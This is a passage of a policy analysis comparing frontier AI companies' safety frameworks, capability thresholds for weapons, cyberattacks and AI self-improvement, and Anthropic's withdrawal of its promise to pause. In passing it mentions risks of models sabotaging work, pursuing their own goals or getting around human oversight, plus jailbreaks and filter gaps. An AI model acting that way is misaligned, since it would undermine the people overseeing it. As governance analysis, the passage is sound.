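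The government's actions in June had already shown why such safeguards matter. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw them. They did not return until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis from October 2026, reports this and adds that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* calls the two interventions "improvised regulation" and attributes them to fears about cyberattacks.

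Officials acted without a published capability threshold. An executive order in June had called for companies to voluntarily give the government early access to their best models, but it disclaimed any licensing requirement. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on its testing framework. Developers therefore couldn't look up which capabilities would prompt government action on their next model, and outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had held Anthropic and OpenAI to the same standard.

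The intervention shows that a government can take a frontier model off the market within days of its release. This weakens any claim that such action is impractical, although removing a model from sale is much easier than stopping a company from training the next one. The intervention also gives AI companies a selfish reason to want a written threshold. They can interpret their own vague promises as they like, but once officials have the power to act, the officials decide what vague wording means.

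By July, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis had all published proposals for independent testing of frontier models before release. According to Axios, all three also want a body that sets standards and can limit access to models it considers too dangerous. They disagree about who should have the final say:

- Amodei wants a federal agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block a release from the first day.
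- Hassabis prefers a body that the industry pays for and the federal government oversees, as in American stockbroking. Its reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition for selling a model.
- Altman proposes an international forum, led by the United States, that would certify companies and countries and deny access to frontier models and markets to those that don't comply.

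Critics quoted by Axios fear that such rules would protect the largest companies, which already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process. The danger is real, and in 2023 OpenAI proposed to address it by exempting everything below a high threshold, which works only if the threshold is written down.

After his hands-off testimony in 2025, Altman returned to something close to the international authority that he and his colleagues had proposed in May 2023. The bodies in all three plans could start work without an agreed level of danger, because they could test models and publish the results before anyone had decided what counts as a failure. But a body will need a standard the first time it has to refuse a model, and Axios's summary of the proposals includes no capability level at which any of the three would do so.

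## Capability thresholds in the companies' published safety frameworks

The companies led by Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have published capability thresholds in safety frameworks that are far more detailed than anything the three leaders have said in interviews. Most of the thresholds restrict the release of a model, but a few would require the company to stop developing it.

### The Seoul commitments

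At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to state the thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, but each company chose its own thresholds. The companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

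The idea of setting thresholds in advance predated the Seoul summit. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that companies set thresholds and safeguards in advance and be prepared to pause development or release if the safeguards were not in place. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and later cited it in its *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) as part of its progress on the summit promises. The Seoul commitments therefore added little to what OpenAI and Anthropic were already doing, and made more difference to companies that had no framework.

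### How a fear becomes a threshold

A company first chooses a harm to track. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria that a harm must meet before the company tracks it closely. There must be a plausible way for frontier AI to cause the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant capability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be one that people can't already cause with existing tools, and its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

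Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement meet these criteria. OpenAI says persuasion does not, and stopped tracking it in April 2025. When a senator pressed Altman in 2023 to name capabilities that should require a licence, his first example was influencing people's behaviour or beliefs.

OpenAI then describes the capability that would enable the harm. A model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to make a known threat. "Counterfactual" assistance is help beyond what the novice could get elsewhere, and OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is sensible because if OpenAI compared each model with the previous year's, every new model might add too little to reach the threshold.

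OpenAI uses automated tests as proxies for dangerous capabilities. Its tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and check whether the model can use relevant tools, for example to order materials online. The company decides beforehand what score suggests that a model may have reached the threshold, and can follow up with slower work such as laboratory studies. It treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because people keep finding ways to get better performance from a model.

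At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, interprets the results. It can decide whether a model has reached the threshold, or ask for more research. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. If the model has reached the High threshold, OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

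OpenAI has promised to act on its own conclusion about all the evidence, rather than on a test score that an outsider could check. This makes the trigger less operational than the tests that inform it.

Anthropic's experience shows why companies avoid tying themselves to particular tests. Its 2023 policy required evaluations every three months and a sixfold safety margin between the models it tested and the dangerous level. These rules were exact enough for outsiders to learn of small breaches. Anthropic (2026) still acknowledges on its policy page that it once finished a set of evaluations three days late, and that it hadn't designed the tests in one domain to establish the margin. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months, dropped the fixed margin, and replaced the specified tests with an overall case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that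 fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious.

By February 2026, Anthropic had found that ruling out that a model had reached its AI research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its reasons for abandoning fixed tests are respectable, but unless a company specifies a test, no one can show that it has failed one.

### Six frameworks compared

The table applies the seven-part test to the strictest rules in six frameworks. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. The company promised in August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), to revise it, but was still applying it in September. Anthropic's is version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as the newest on 2 December. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its threshold definitions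 in September 2025, and in April 2026 it added another kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas. The table uses Meta's and Amazon's frameworks from February 2025 and xAI's from August 2025. Any of these three companies may have revised its framework since.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Critical" ability in weapons, cyberattacks or self-improvement | Four thresholds, including a doubled rate of AI progress | Critical capability levels, including faster AI research | Model would uniquely enable a listed catastrophe | Expert-level help with weapons or hacking, or full automation of AI research | Model answers 1 in 20 restricted questions, or is dishonest in half of test cases |
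| Measurement | Tests plus overall judgment | Evidence and argument, no fixed tests | Early-warning tests plus overall assessment | Tests and expert exercises, no pass marks | Tests and expert exercises, no pass marks | Stated rates on tests |
| Judge | Company leadership, with advice from an internal group | Chief executive and a designated officer | Internal governance bodies | Company leadership | Company leadership | The company |
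| Side conditions | May relax safeguards if a rival releases a similar system without them | Promised delays depend on rivals | Adoption may depend on rivals | Counts only what the model uniquely enables | Counts only help beyond public tools | None stated |
| Action | Halt development | Publish risk analysis; delay development in two cases | Review a safety case before launch and before large-scale internal use for AI research | Stop development | No release without safeguards | No release |
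| Resumption | OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards | Strong argument that risk is contained, or loss of lead | Approved safety case | Safeguards lower the risk | Safeguards judged adequate | Rate falls below the limit |
| Rule for changes | Company may revise, with a change log | Board approves; new text public by the day it takes effect | Company may revise | Company may revise | Company may revise | Company may revise |

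xAI has the most operational triggers in the table, because two people running the same tests should get similar rates. But the tests measure how a model behaves, not what it can do. A model that could design a new pathogen would pass if it refused nearly all of the questions. xAI's limits could therefore stay fixed while its models became far more capable, which makes them almost useless for deciding when to slow down.

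Each company also makes the final decision itself. Anthropic involves outsiders the most. If a model crosses its threshold for AI research and the company redacts important parts of its risk report, at least one external reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic must see the private version and comment publicly. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, still decide whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on comparisons with other developers, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, must also approve the report.

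### Limits on release and limits on development

A company that holds back a release loses revenue, which may eventually slow it down, but it can keep training better models in the meantime. The July 2026 incident also began in a test environment, where a limit on release would not have applied.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels of capability. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. The High level mainly restricts release, though it also requires security during development. In cybersecurity, it requires protection against a misaligned model before OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company. The Critical level restricts development itself, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI's separate framework for complying with California and EU law is narrower. It covers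 released models, and internal ones only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

The Critical rule is the clearest commitment to stop in OpenAI's and Anthropic's current frameworks, but it is oddly worded. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has "specified" the safeguards that a Critical model needs. Taken literally, this would let OpenAI end the halt by writing a document. Elsewhere the framework requires the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently during development, so OpenAI would also have to put them in place. In April 2025, however, nobody knew what those safeguards would be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the April 2025 version, pointed out that the company hadn't yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

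OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, which meant it expected to change the rule before having to follow it. OpenAI had not made that update when it published *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026, which placed a model at Critical for cybersecurity under the existing framework.

Meta made a similar distinction in its 2025 text. Meta said it would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophe, and would stop developing one that uniquely enabled a catastrophe if it couldn't reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" weakens the commitment to stop, because it would no longer apply to Meta's model once a rival's model could enable the same catastrophe.

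Anthropic promises to delay development only in certain situations that depend on its rivals. Before it rewrote its safety framework in February 2026, it had a broader promise to pause when safeguards were not ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company now writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but it does not commit to doing so.

### AI that speeds up AI research

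For most dangers, limiting a model's release at least keeps it away from people who might misuse it. AI research is different because the company that built the model is also its most important user, and it can still use an unreleased model to help make the model's successors.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. A model at this level needs stronger security, but OpenAI can keep using it for research. The framework includes no test for how good a mid-career engineer is, so it is unclear how the automated research "intern" that OpenAI announced in September 2026 compares with this assistant.

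A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold when it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI accepts either of two signs of this. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a model that produces a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

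Anthropic's threshold also has two versions. Its models meet the first if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. They meet the second if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has two parts:

- The company must observe or expect AI capabilities as a whole to improve at twice the old rate. The old rate is both what it would otherwise expect and the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.
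- It must be plausible that automated research is responsible for much of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to still faster progress. More staff or more chips would not count.

AI could double the pace at which methods improve and still fall short of doubling the overall rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of the methods that use it each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement overall. Progress has doubled if one year brings the 81-fold improvement that would normally take two. If computing power still triples but AI doubles the pace at which methods improve, they become nine times as efficient in a year, and the overall improvement is 27-fold, or a year and a half of normal progress. To reach 81-fold, methods would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of normal improvement in one.

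Anthropic has changed the wording of this threshold twice since introducing this version of the policy in February 2026. The original wording referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April the company clarified that it meant overall progress in AI. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools.

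The July change makes the threshold harder to reach. If AI doubled the pace of progress while a chip shortage halved it, the measured rate would stay the same and the threshold wouldn't be met, even though AI accounted for half of all progress. Anthropic argues that such a trend need not accelerate, and that the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. But once the shortage ended, the rate could double without further advances in AI's abilities.

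The timing also looks suspicious, because the change took effect a week before the date of the models that METR thought might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic did explain the change publicly, writing that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The revision kept Anthropic below its threshold only briefly. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets the company act on what it expects. They also settle the earlier dispute over whether the threshold had been reached,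 at least in Anthropic's own judgment.

Two other companies had written thresholds for AI research by 2025. Google DeepMind's included a model whose use had made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate, but didn't specify how much faster. Amazon's was AI replacing human researchers altogether. Someone who thought AI had doubled the pace of research could argue that it had crossed Google DeepMind's threshold, but it would not have crossed Amazon's as long as people still set the direction of the research.

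### How late is a fivefold speed-up?

The May 2026 post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that OpenAI's Critical threshold would take effect far too late, because AI could make so much progress while the company waited for a lagging indicator.

If AI progress must run at five times its old speed for seven months before it counts, 35 months of progress at the old rate will already have happened, 28 more than usual. At one generation every four weeks, seven improvements like the one from o1 to o3 could happen in that time. The post's figure of about three years is rounded from 30 months, which assumes that "several months" means six. If it meant three, the figure would be 15 months.

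The calculation favors OpenAI because it assumes that progress immediately jumps to five times its old speed and stays there. If progress rose steadily from one to five times the old speed over a year, that year would bring another 36 months of progress. The post's author expects research to keep accelerating, to ten or twenty times the old speed. By comparison, seven months at Anthropic's doubled rate would bring 14 months of progress.

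The post also objects that nobody can measure the lagging indicator, because OpenAI hasn't defined a generational improvement or how to compare one with another. It criticises the lack of outside judges too. According to the report on GPT-5.5, outside evaluators tested the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity, but not its capacity for self-improvement. Under its framework, OpenAI decides whether a release warrants deeper testing by outsiders, and brings them in if they are available.

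The post proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body. Two months is about how long a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, would accept. The post concedes that the exact figure is somewhat arbitrary, and estimates that it leaves roughly two years to prepare if time horizons double every 3.5 months.

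This would give OpenAI's threshold the number and outside judge it lacks, but the number needs more work. If two months means full-time work, it is about 350 hours. Starting from the 12 hours Cotra reported for Claude Opus 4.6, models would reach that about 17 months after Opus 4.6. If it means two months around the clock, it is about 1,460 hours, which models would reach after about 24 months. Even 350 hours is more than twenty times the level above which METR considered its measurements unreliable in May. METR's tasks also come mostly from software, and writing a good program doesn't show that a model can choose a research question.

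OpenAI's version is better than the post suggests. Either of its two indicators is enough, so the company would have to act on a superhuman research agent without waiting for months of faster progress. The post dismisses this indicator because the model would already be better than the best human researchers. It is fair to object that this is too late, but the 35-month delay applies only if OpenAI fails to recognise such an agent when it has one. OpenAI also requires extra safeguards while it develops any model it forecasts will reach Critical.

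Waiting several months and setting a high multiple both protect against false alarms, since two large improvements could arrive close together by chance. The post cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that training methods double in efficiency every 4.5 to 14.3 months. The top of that range is about 3.2 times the bottom, so a twofold change in the pace of progress could easily be measurement error. A fivefold change would be easier to recognise. The post uses the estimate to criticise OpenAI, but it is a bigger problem for Anthropic's threshold.

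The companies also attach very different actions to their thresholds. OpenAI promises to halt development, which would be expensive, so it has reason to want strong evidence first. Anthropic recognised its threshold early, based on a forecast, but this did not oblige it to stop. Its plans at this level include research into much stronger security, complete logs of critical AI development work, and systematic tests of how its models behave. A company can more easily admit to reaching a threshold when doing so requires little of it. To slow frontier development in time, a framework would need a trigger as early as Anthropic's and an action as strong as OpenAI's, and neither company has published that combination.

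### Grading the frameworks

In December 2025, the research group SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. SaferAI scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave reasons for each score. Overall scores ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, a Canadian developer, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

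SaferAI sorted the criteria into four groups. The table gives the median for each group and the score a company could reach by copying the best of its peers.

| Group | Median | Best of all peers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and other risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks, including thresholds | 17% | 39% |

Companies could greatly improve their governance by copying one another, but copying would do less to fix their thresholds, because even the best ones are weak by SaferAI's standard. No company scored 25 percent or more on defining how much risk it would accept.

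The criterion on pausing development follows from SaferAI's view of how a framework should work. For each danger, a company should have one measure of risk and another of how well its safeguards work. When the risk measure passes a set level, the safeguard measure must reach a set level too. The company should also commit that, if its safeguards can't reach that level, it will pause development or deployment until they do. Without this commitment, the framework wouldn't require the company to do anything when its safeguards fall short.

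Most companies were vague about pausing, writing that they "may consider" it or would take such steps "as appropriate", and they often left unclear who had the final decision or a veto. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the policies' shared features. A policy can include a clause about halting and still leave the company free to continue.

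SaferAI graded the companies' written frameworks, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework. SaferAI acknowledges that low scores may be natural for such a young field and that scoring involves judgment. Anthropic's top score is now out of date because the company replaced the policy that was graded two months later.

### The words that remain open

OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks contain several parts of a testable promise that their leaders' statements lack. They describe particular capabilities and specify who decides, what the company will do next, and how the framework can be changed. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish the new text and record the differences, but it can do so on the day the text takes effect, so outsiders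 have no guaranteed warning. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

Most of the remaining ambiguity is in the adjectives and adverbs. Under OpenAI's framework, people could disagree about whether help with a weapon is "meaningful", whether a research agent is "superhuman", and whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Under Anthropic's, they could disagree about how much of a speed-up is "substantially attributable" to AI and what counts as a "strong argument" that catastrophic risk is contained.

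Not all the vague words in these frameworks favour the company. Anthropic only has to find it "plausible" that automated research caused a doubling, so the threshold can be met even if the cause is in doubt. A word such as "sufficiently" gives a company more discretion, because it applies to when work may continue, and the company's leaders decide what is sufficient while the delay costs them money.

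OpenAI has since suggested a design that relies less on recognising a dangerous capability. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Developers would have to justify continuing even if nobody agreed that the model had become superhuman. People could still disagree about whether the documentation was good enough. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still writing the framework that would put the requirement into effect.

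## Anthropic's promise to pause and its withdrawal

Anthropic made the most explicit promise to pause of any leading AI company, and the promise stayed in its Responsible Scaling Policy for 29 months. In the first version, which took effect on 19 September 2023, the company promised in bold type on the second page to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the passage. PC Gamer quotes another passage, in which Anthropic wrote that its system "implicitly requires" it to pause training temporarily in the same circumstances.

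Anthropic's promise to pause was implicit because its main promise was to have safeguards in place before its models needed them, and it would pause only if it failed to do so.

### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was for models that had not reached a dangerous threshold. ASL-3 was mainly for models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. ASL-3 included a deployment standard and a security standard, which were meant to stop users from misusing the model and thieves from copying its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), respectively.

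Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it didn't yet know what safeguards such capable models would need. It promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. The pause would have had a stated trigger at every stage, as long as Anthropic kept defining the next level's tests on time.

In its later announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic said it had hoped the policy would lead its own staff to treat safeguards as requirements for training and launching models, and lead other companies to adopt similar policies. It had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act too.

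The 2023 text had one exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it.

One early critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, for how long, or which safeguards would let it continue. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. He had a good case for ASL-3, but for ASL-4 he could point only to the company's promise to write the conditions later.

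### Versions 2.0 to 2.2

Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but it relaxed the testing rules and removed one of the triggers. Under the 2023 version, a model that could replicate and adapt autonomously would have automatically needed stricter safeguards. Anthropic now treated that ability as a "checkpoint" that called for more tests and faster preparation, because it no longer thought ASL-3 was necessary at the level of ability it had first considered.

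In October 2024 Anthropic also widened the exception to its promise, which in 2023 had covered only emergencies. According to GovAI, the company could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. To do so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

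Version 2.1, from March 2025, split the threshold for AI research in two. A model would reach the lower threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the next level's tests in advance. It argued that dangerous capabilities don't emerge in distinct levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This removed the only deadline for defining ASL-4, though the new approach may be better science.

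Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, changed a footnote on the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded theft by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and it now excluded theft by any insider who was sophisticated or working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that ASL-3 was about large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft by one of a few employees. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic eased the standard in the month it first had to meet it.

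The opening sentence of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

### The third safety level, May 2025

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the relevant models in May 2025. The deployment safeguards included classifiers, separate systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content.

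Anthropic had not established that any model had crossed the threshold for weapons. It has since explained that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but that these results don't show the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models come out before they finish. In cases like this, the company adopts the safeguards as a precaution.

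Anthropic's action on biology counts as honouring the promise. Since version 2.0, Anthropic had required itself to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Once it could no longer make that case for biology, its own rules gave it good reason to act without waiting for proof of danger. Putting the burden of proof on safety in this way allows a company to keep its promise even when its tests are inconclusive.

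But the activation did not test the promise to pause. Anthropic had the safeguards ready "at reasonable costs", as it later put it, so it could keep the promise without holding back its next model.

The safeguards also had a gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on those chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in August 2026. Its policy allowed access controls and monitoring to replace some safeguards for internal use and for sufficiently trusted users, so whether the gap broke the standard depends on how carefully Anthropic vetted and monitored its contractors.

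### What version 3.0 removed

By early 2026, Anthropic was most worried about AI R&D-4, the lower of its thresholds for AI research. On 10 February, the company determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold, but said that it was becoming hard to rule out. If a model did reach it, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. Anthropic chose to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.

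Two weeks later, on 24 February, it replaced the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) differs from its predecessor in four ways that matter for a pause:

- Anthropic removed the wording that committed it not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.
- It stopped defining safety levels for future models. "ASL" now describes only the safeguards it already has.
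- It dropped AI R&D-4 and the affirmative case that went with it. The remaining threshold for AI research was based on the old AI R&D-5.
- It turned its plans for much stronger security, able to resist theft by states, into a recommendation for the whole industry.

Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place, and it promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals did.

The second of these changes can be defended as honesty about what the company didn't know, but the third is harder to defend because Anthropic removed a threshold two weeks after admitting that it could barely show its model was below it. The sabotage report and the new risk reports include some of what an affirmative case would cover, but Anthropic no longer has to show that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level before continuing.

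### What replaced the pause

The new policy has two lists of safeguards, one of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and one of what it thinks every frontier developer should do. The second list is much more demanding. It includes a recommendation that developers make a "strong argument", at several thresholds, that their models will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the second list "unilaterally", and under an appendix, some delays depend on what competitors do.

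Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out its goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company describes these as public goals that it will grade itself on, "not hard commitments". Some are quite specific. One was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons that would match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached this goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounties that ran from April to September.

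Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months that explains what its models can do, including some it uses only internally, which safeguards it has, how much risk remains, and why it believes the benefits justify that risk. If Anthropic believes the industry as a whole poses a high risk and goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must say so and describe how it has tried to get governments to act.

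Finally, outside experts must review a report if it covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. They see a nearly complete text and publish comments, but they can't stop anything. Anthropic began trying out such reviews before it had to. In May 2026 METR (2026) published two reviews of the first risk report's section on automated research. One assessed the text as METR had received it, and the other anticipated Anthropic's changes. METR advised readers to rely on the first review.

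### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite: its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, Washington had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that meeting the strongest of RAND's security standards is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community.

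The ambiguity was a real problem, but Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 shows that a company can handle it by taking precautions when in doubt. Anthropic complained partly that it had a weak case for asking rivals and governments to act if it could not say that a model was dangerous. That explains why the company found the thresholds disappointing as a signal to others, but not why they could no longer bind Anthropic itself.

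A better reason for withdrawing the promise is that the higher levels are hard to meet. If nobody can build the required safeguards, a company that pauses until it has them may pause indefinitely. Anthropic could have made ASL-4 easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

The company also made the argument about less careful rivals that it repeated in June, and added that it would lose its ability to do safety research if it fell behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", as Semafor and others reported. Anthropic withdrew the promise because it expected the promise to become too burdensome, but acknowledged in the new policy that "this situation has not yet arisen".

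### A correction or a broken promise?

GovAI's analysts first reacted negatively to the change, then came to view it more favourably. They point out that the exception in the old policy had always made the pause conditional, and they already doubted that Anthropic would carry it out. Under the old policy, though, Anthropic's default was strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals did not match them. Its default is now weaker safeguards, which it strengthens if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

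In their view, Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and fall behind. It could keep the wording and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer more information instead. They prefer the third. They also note another bad incentive in the old policy, which Anthropic itself had cited. Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to admit it.

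Their concerns are still serious. They think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning because of the sacrifice it required, and no risk report will have the same effect. They suggest modest commitments that Anthropic could still have made alone, such as minimum spending on its safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability.

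Mowshowitz agrees that withdrawing the promise openly was better than quietly breaking it later. But he thinks Anthropic did break promises that people had relied on, and that it should lose trust as a result. His main evidence is how employees had described the policy. Oliver Habryka, a persistent critic of the company, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them, like Ulysses tied to the mast. Habryka also set up a prediction market on whether the commitments would ever force a pause, and by April 2026 the market probability was roughly zero.

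Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been more cautious from the start. In 2024 he wrote that many early tests might soon look ill-conceived. This is consistent with his defence of the rewrite, which Mowshowitz summarises as an argument that companies don't yet know enough to choose binding commitments well. Kaplan denied that Anthropic had made "any kind of U-turn".

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, gave the most useful defence of the new version. He thinks that precise thresholds written years ahead distort a company's priorities, and that outsiders can hold Anthropic to account better when it publishes more about its risks. But he concedes that much of the 2023 text, and many employees' statements about it, made the commitments sound far firmer than they proved to be, and he counts himself among those who showed poor judgment.

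Thomas also revealed that staff were discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025. Anthropic then published versions 2.1 and 2.2, and version 2.2 still described the policy as a public commitment. The early discussions don't show that Anthropic had already decided on the change, and Mowshowitz heard that the board approved it only shortly before its release. Still, for about a year the public was relying on wording that the company was already thinking of replacing.

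The exception and the right to revise allowed Anthropic to withdraw the promise without violating its written terms, but the withdrawal still broke the promise as the public understood it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, observes that the whole point of a commitment is that others can rely on it when circumstances are unfavourable. Anthropic cited such circumstances as its reason for withdrawing the promise.

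Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on transparency. But without a threshold that could halt development, he feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

### The revisions since February 2026

Anthropic has revised version 3.0 four times. In April it responded to critics by clarifying that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Every company has that freedom, so the clarification did not restore the promise.

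Later that month, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of any risk report and to approve the reviewers. In May the company rewrote its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The threshold had covered models that could significantly help someone cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. It now covers models that could replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists whom a weapons team would otherwise need, and it includes damage comparable to that of COVID-19.

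Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) changed the AI research threshold again and required the company to disclose each redaction in its public risk reports. It also reduced the number of employees guaranteed a completely unredacted report, from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200. Anthropic had presented wide internal circulation as a safeguard, because employees could object if the public version was misleading. Two hundred readers may be enough for that safeguard to work, but Anthropic has more say over who those readers are.

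### The August 2026 risk report

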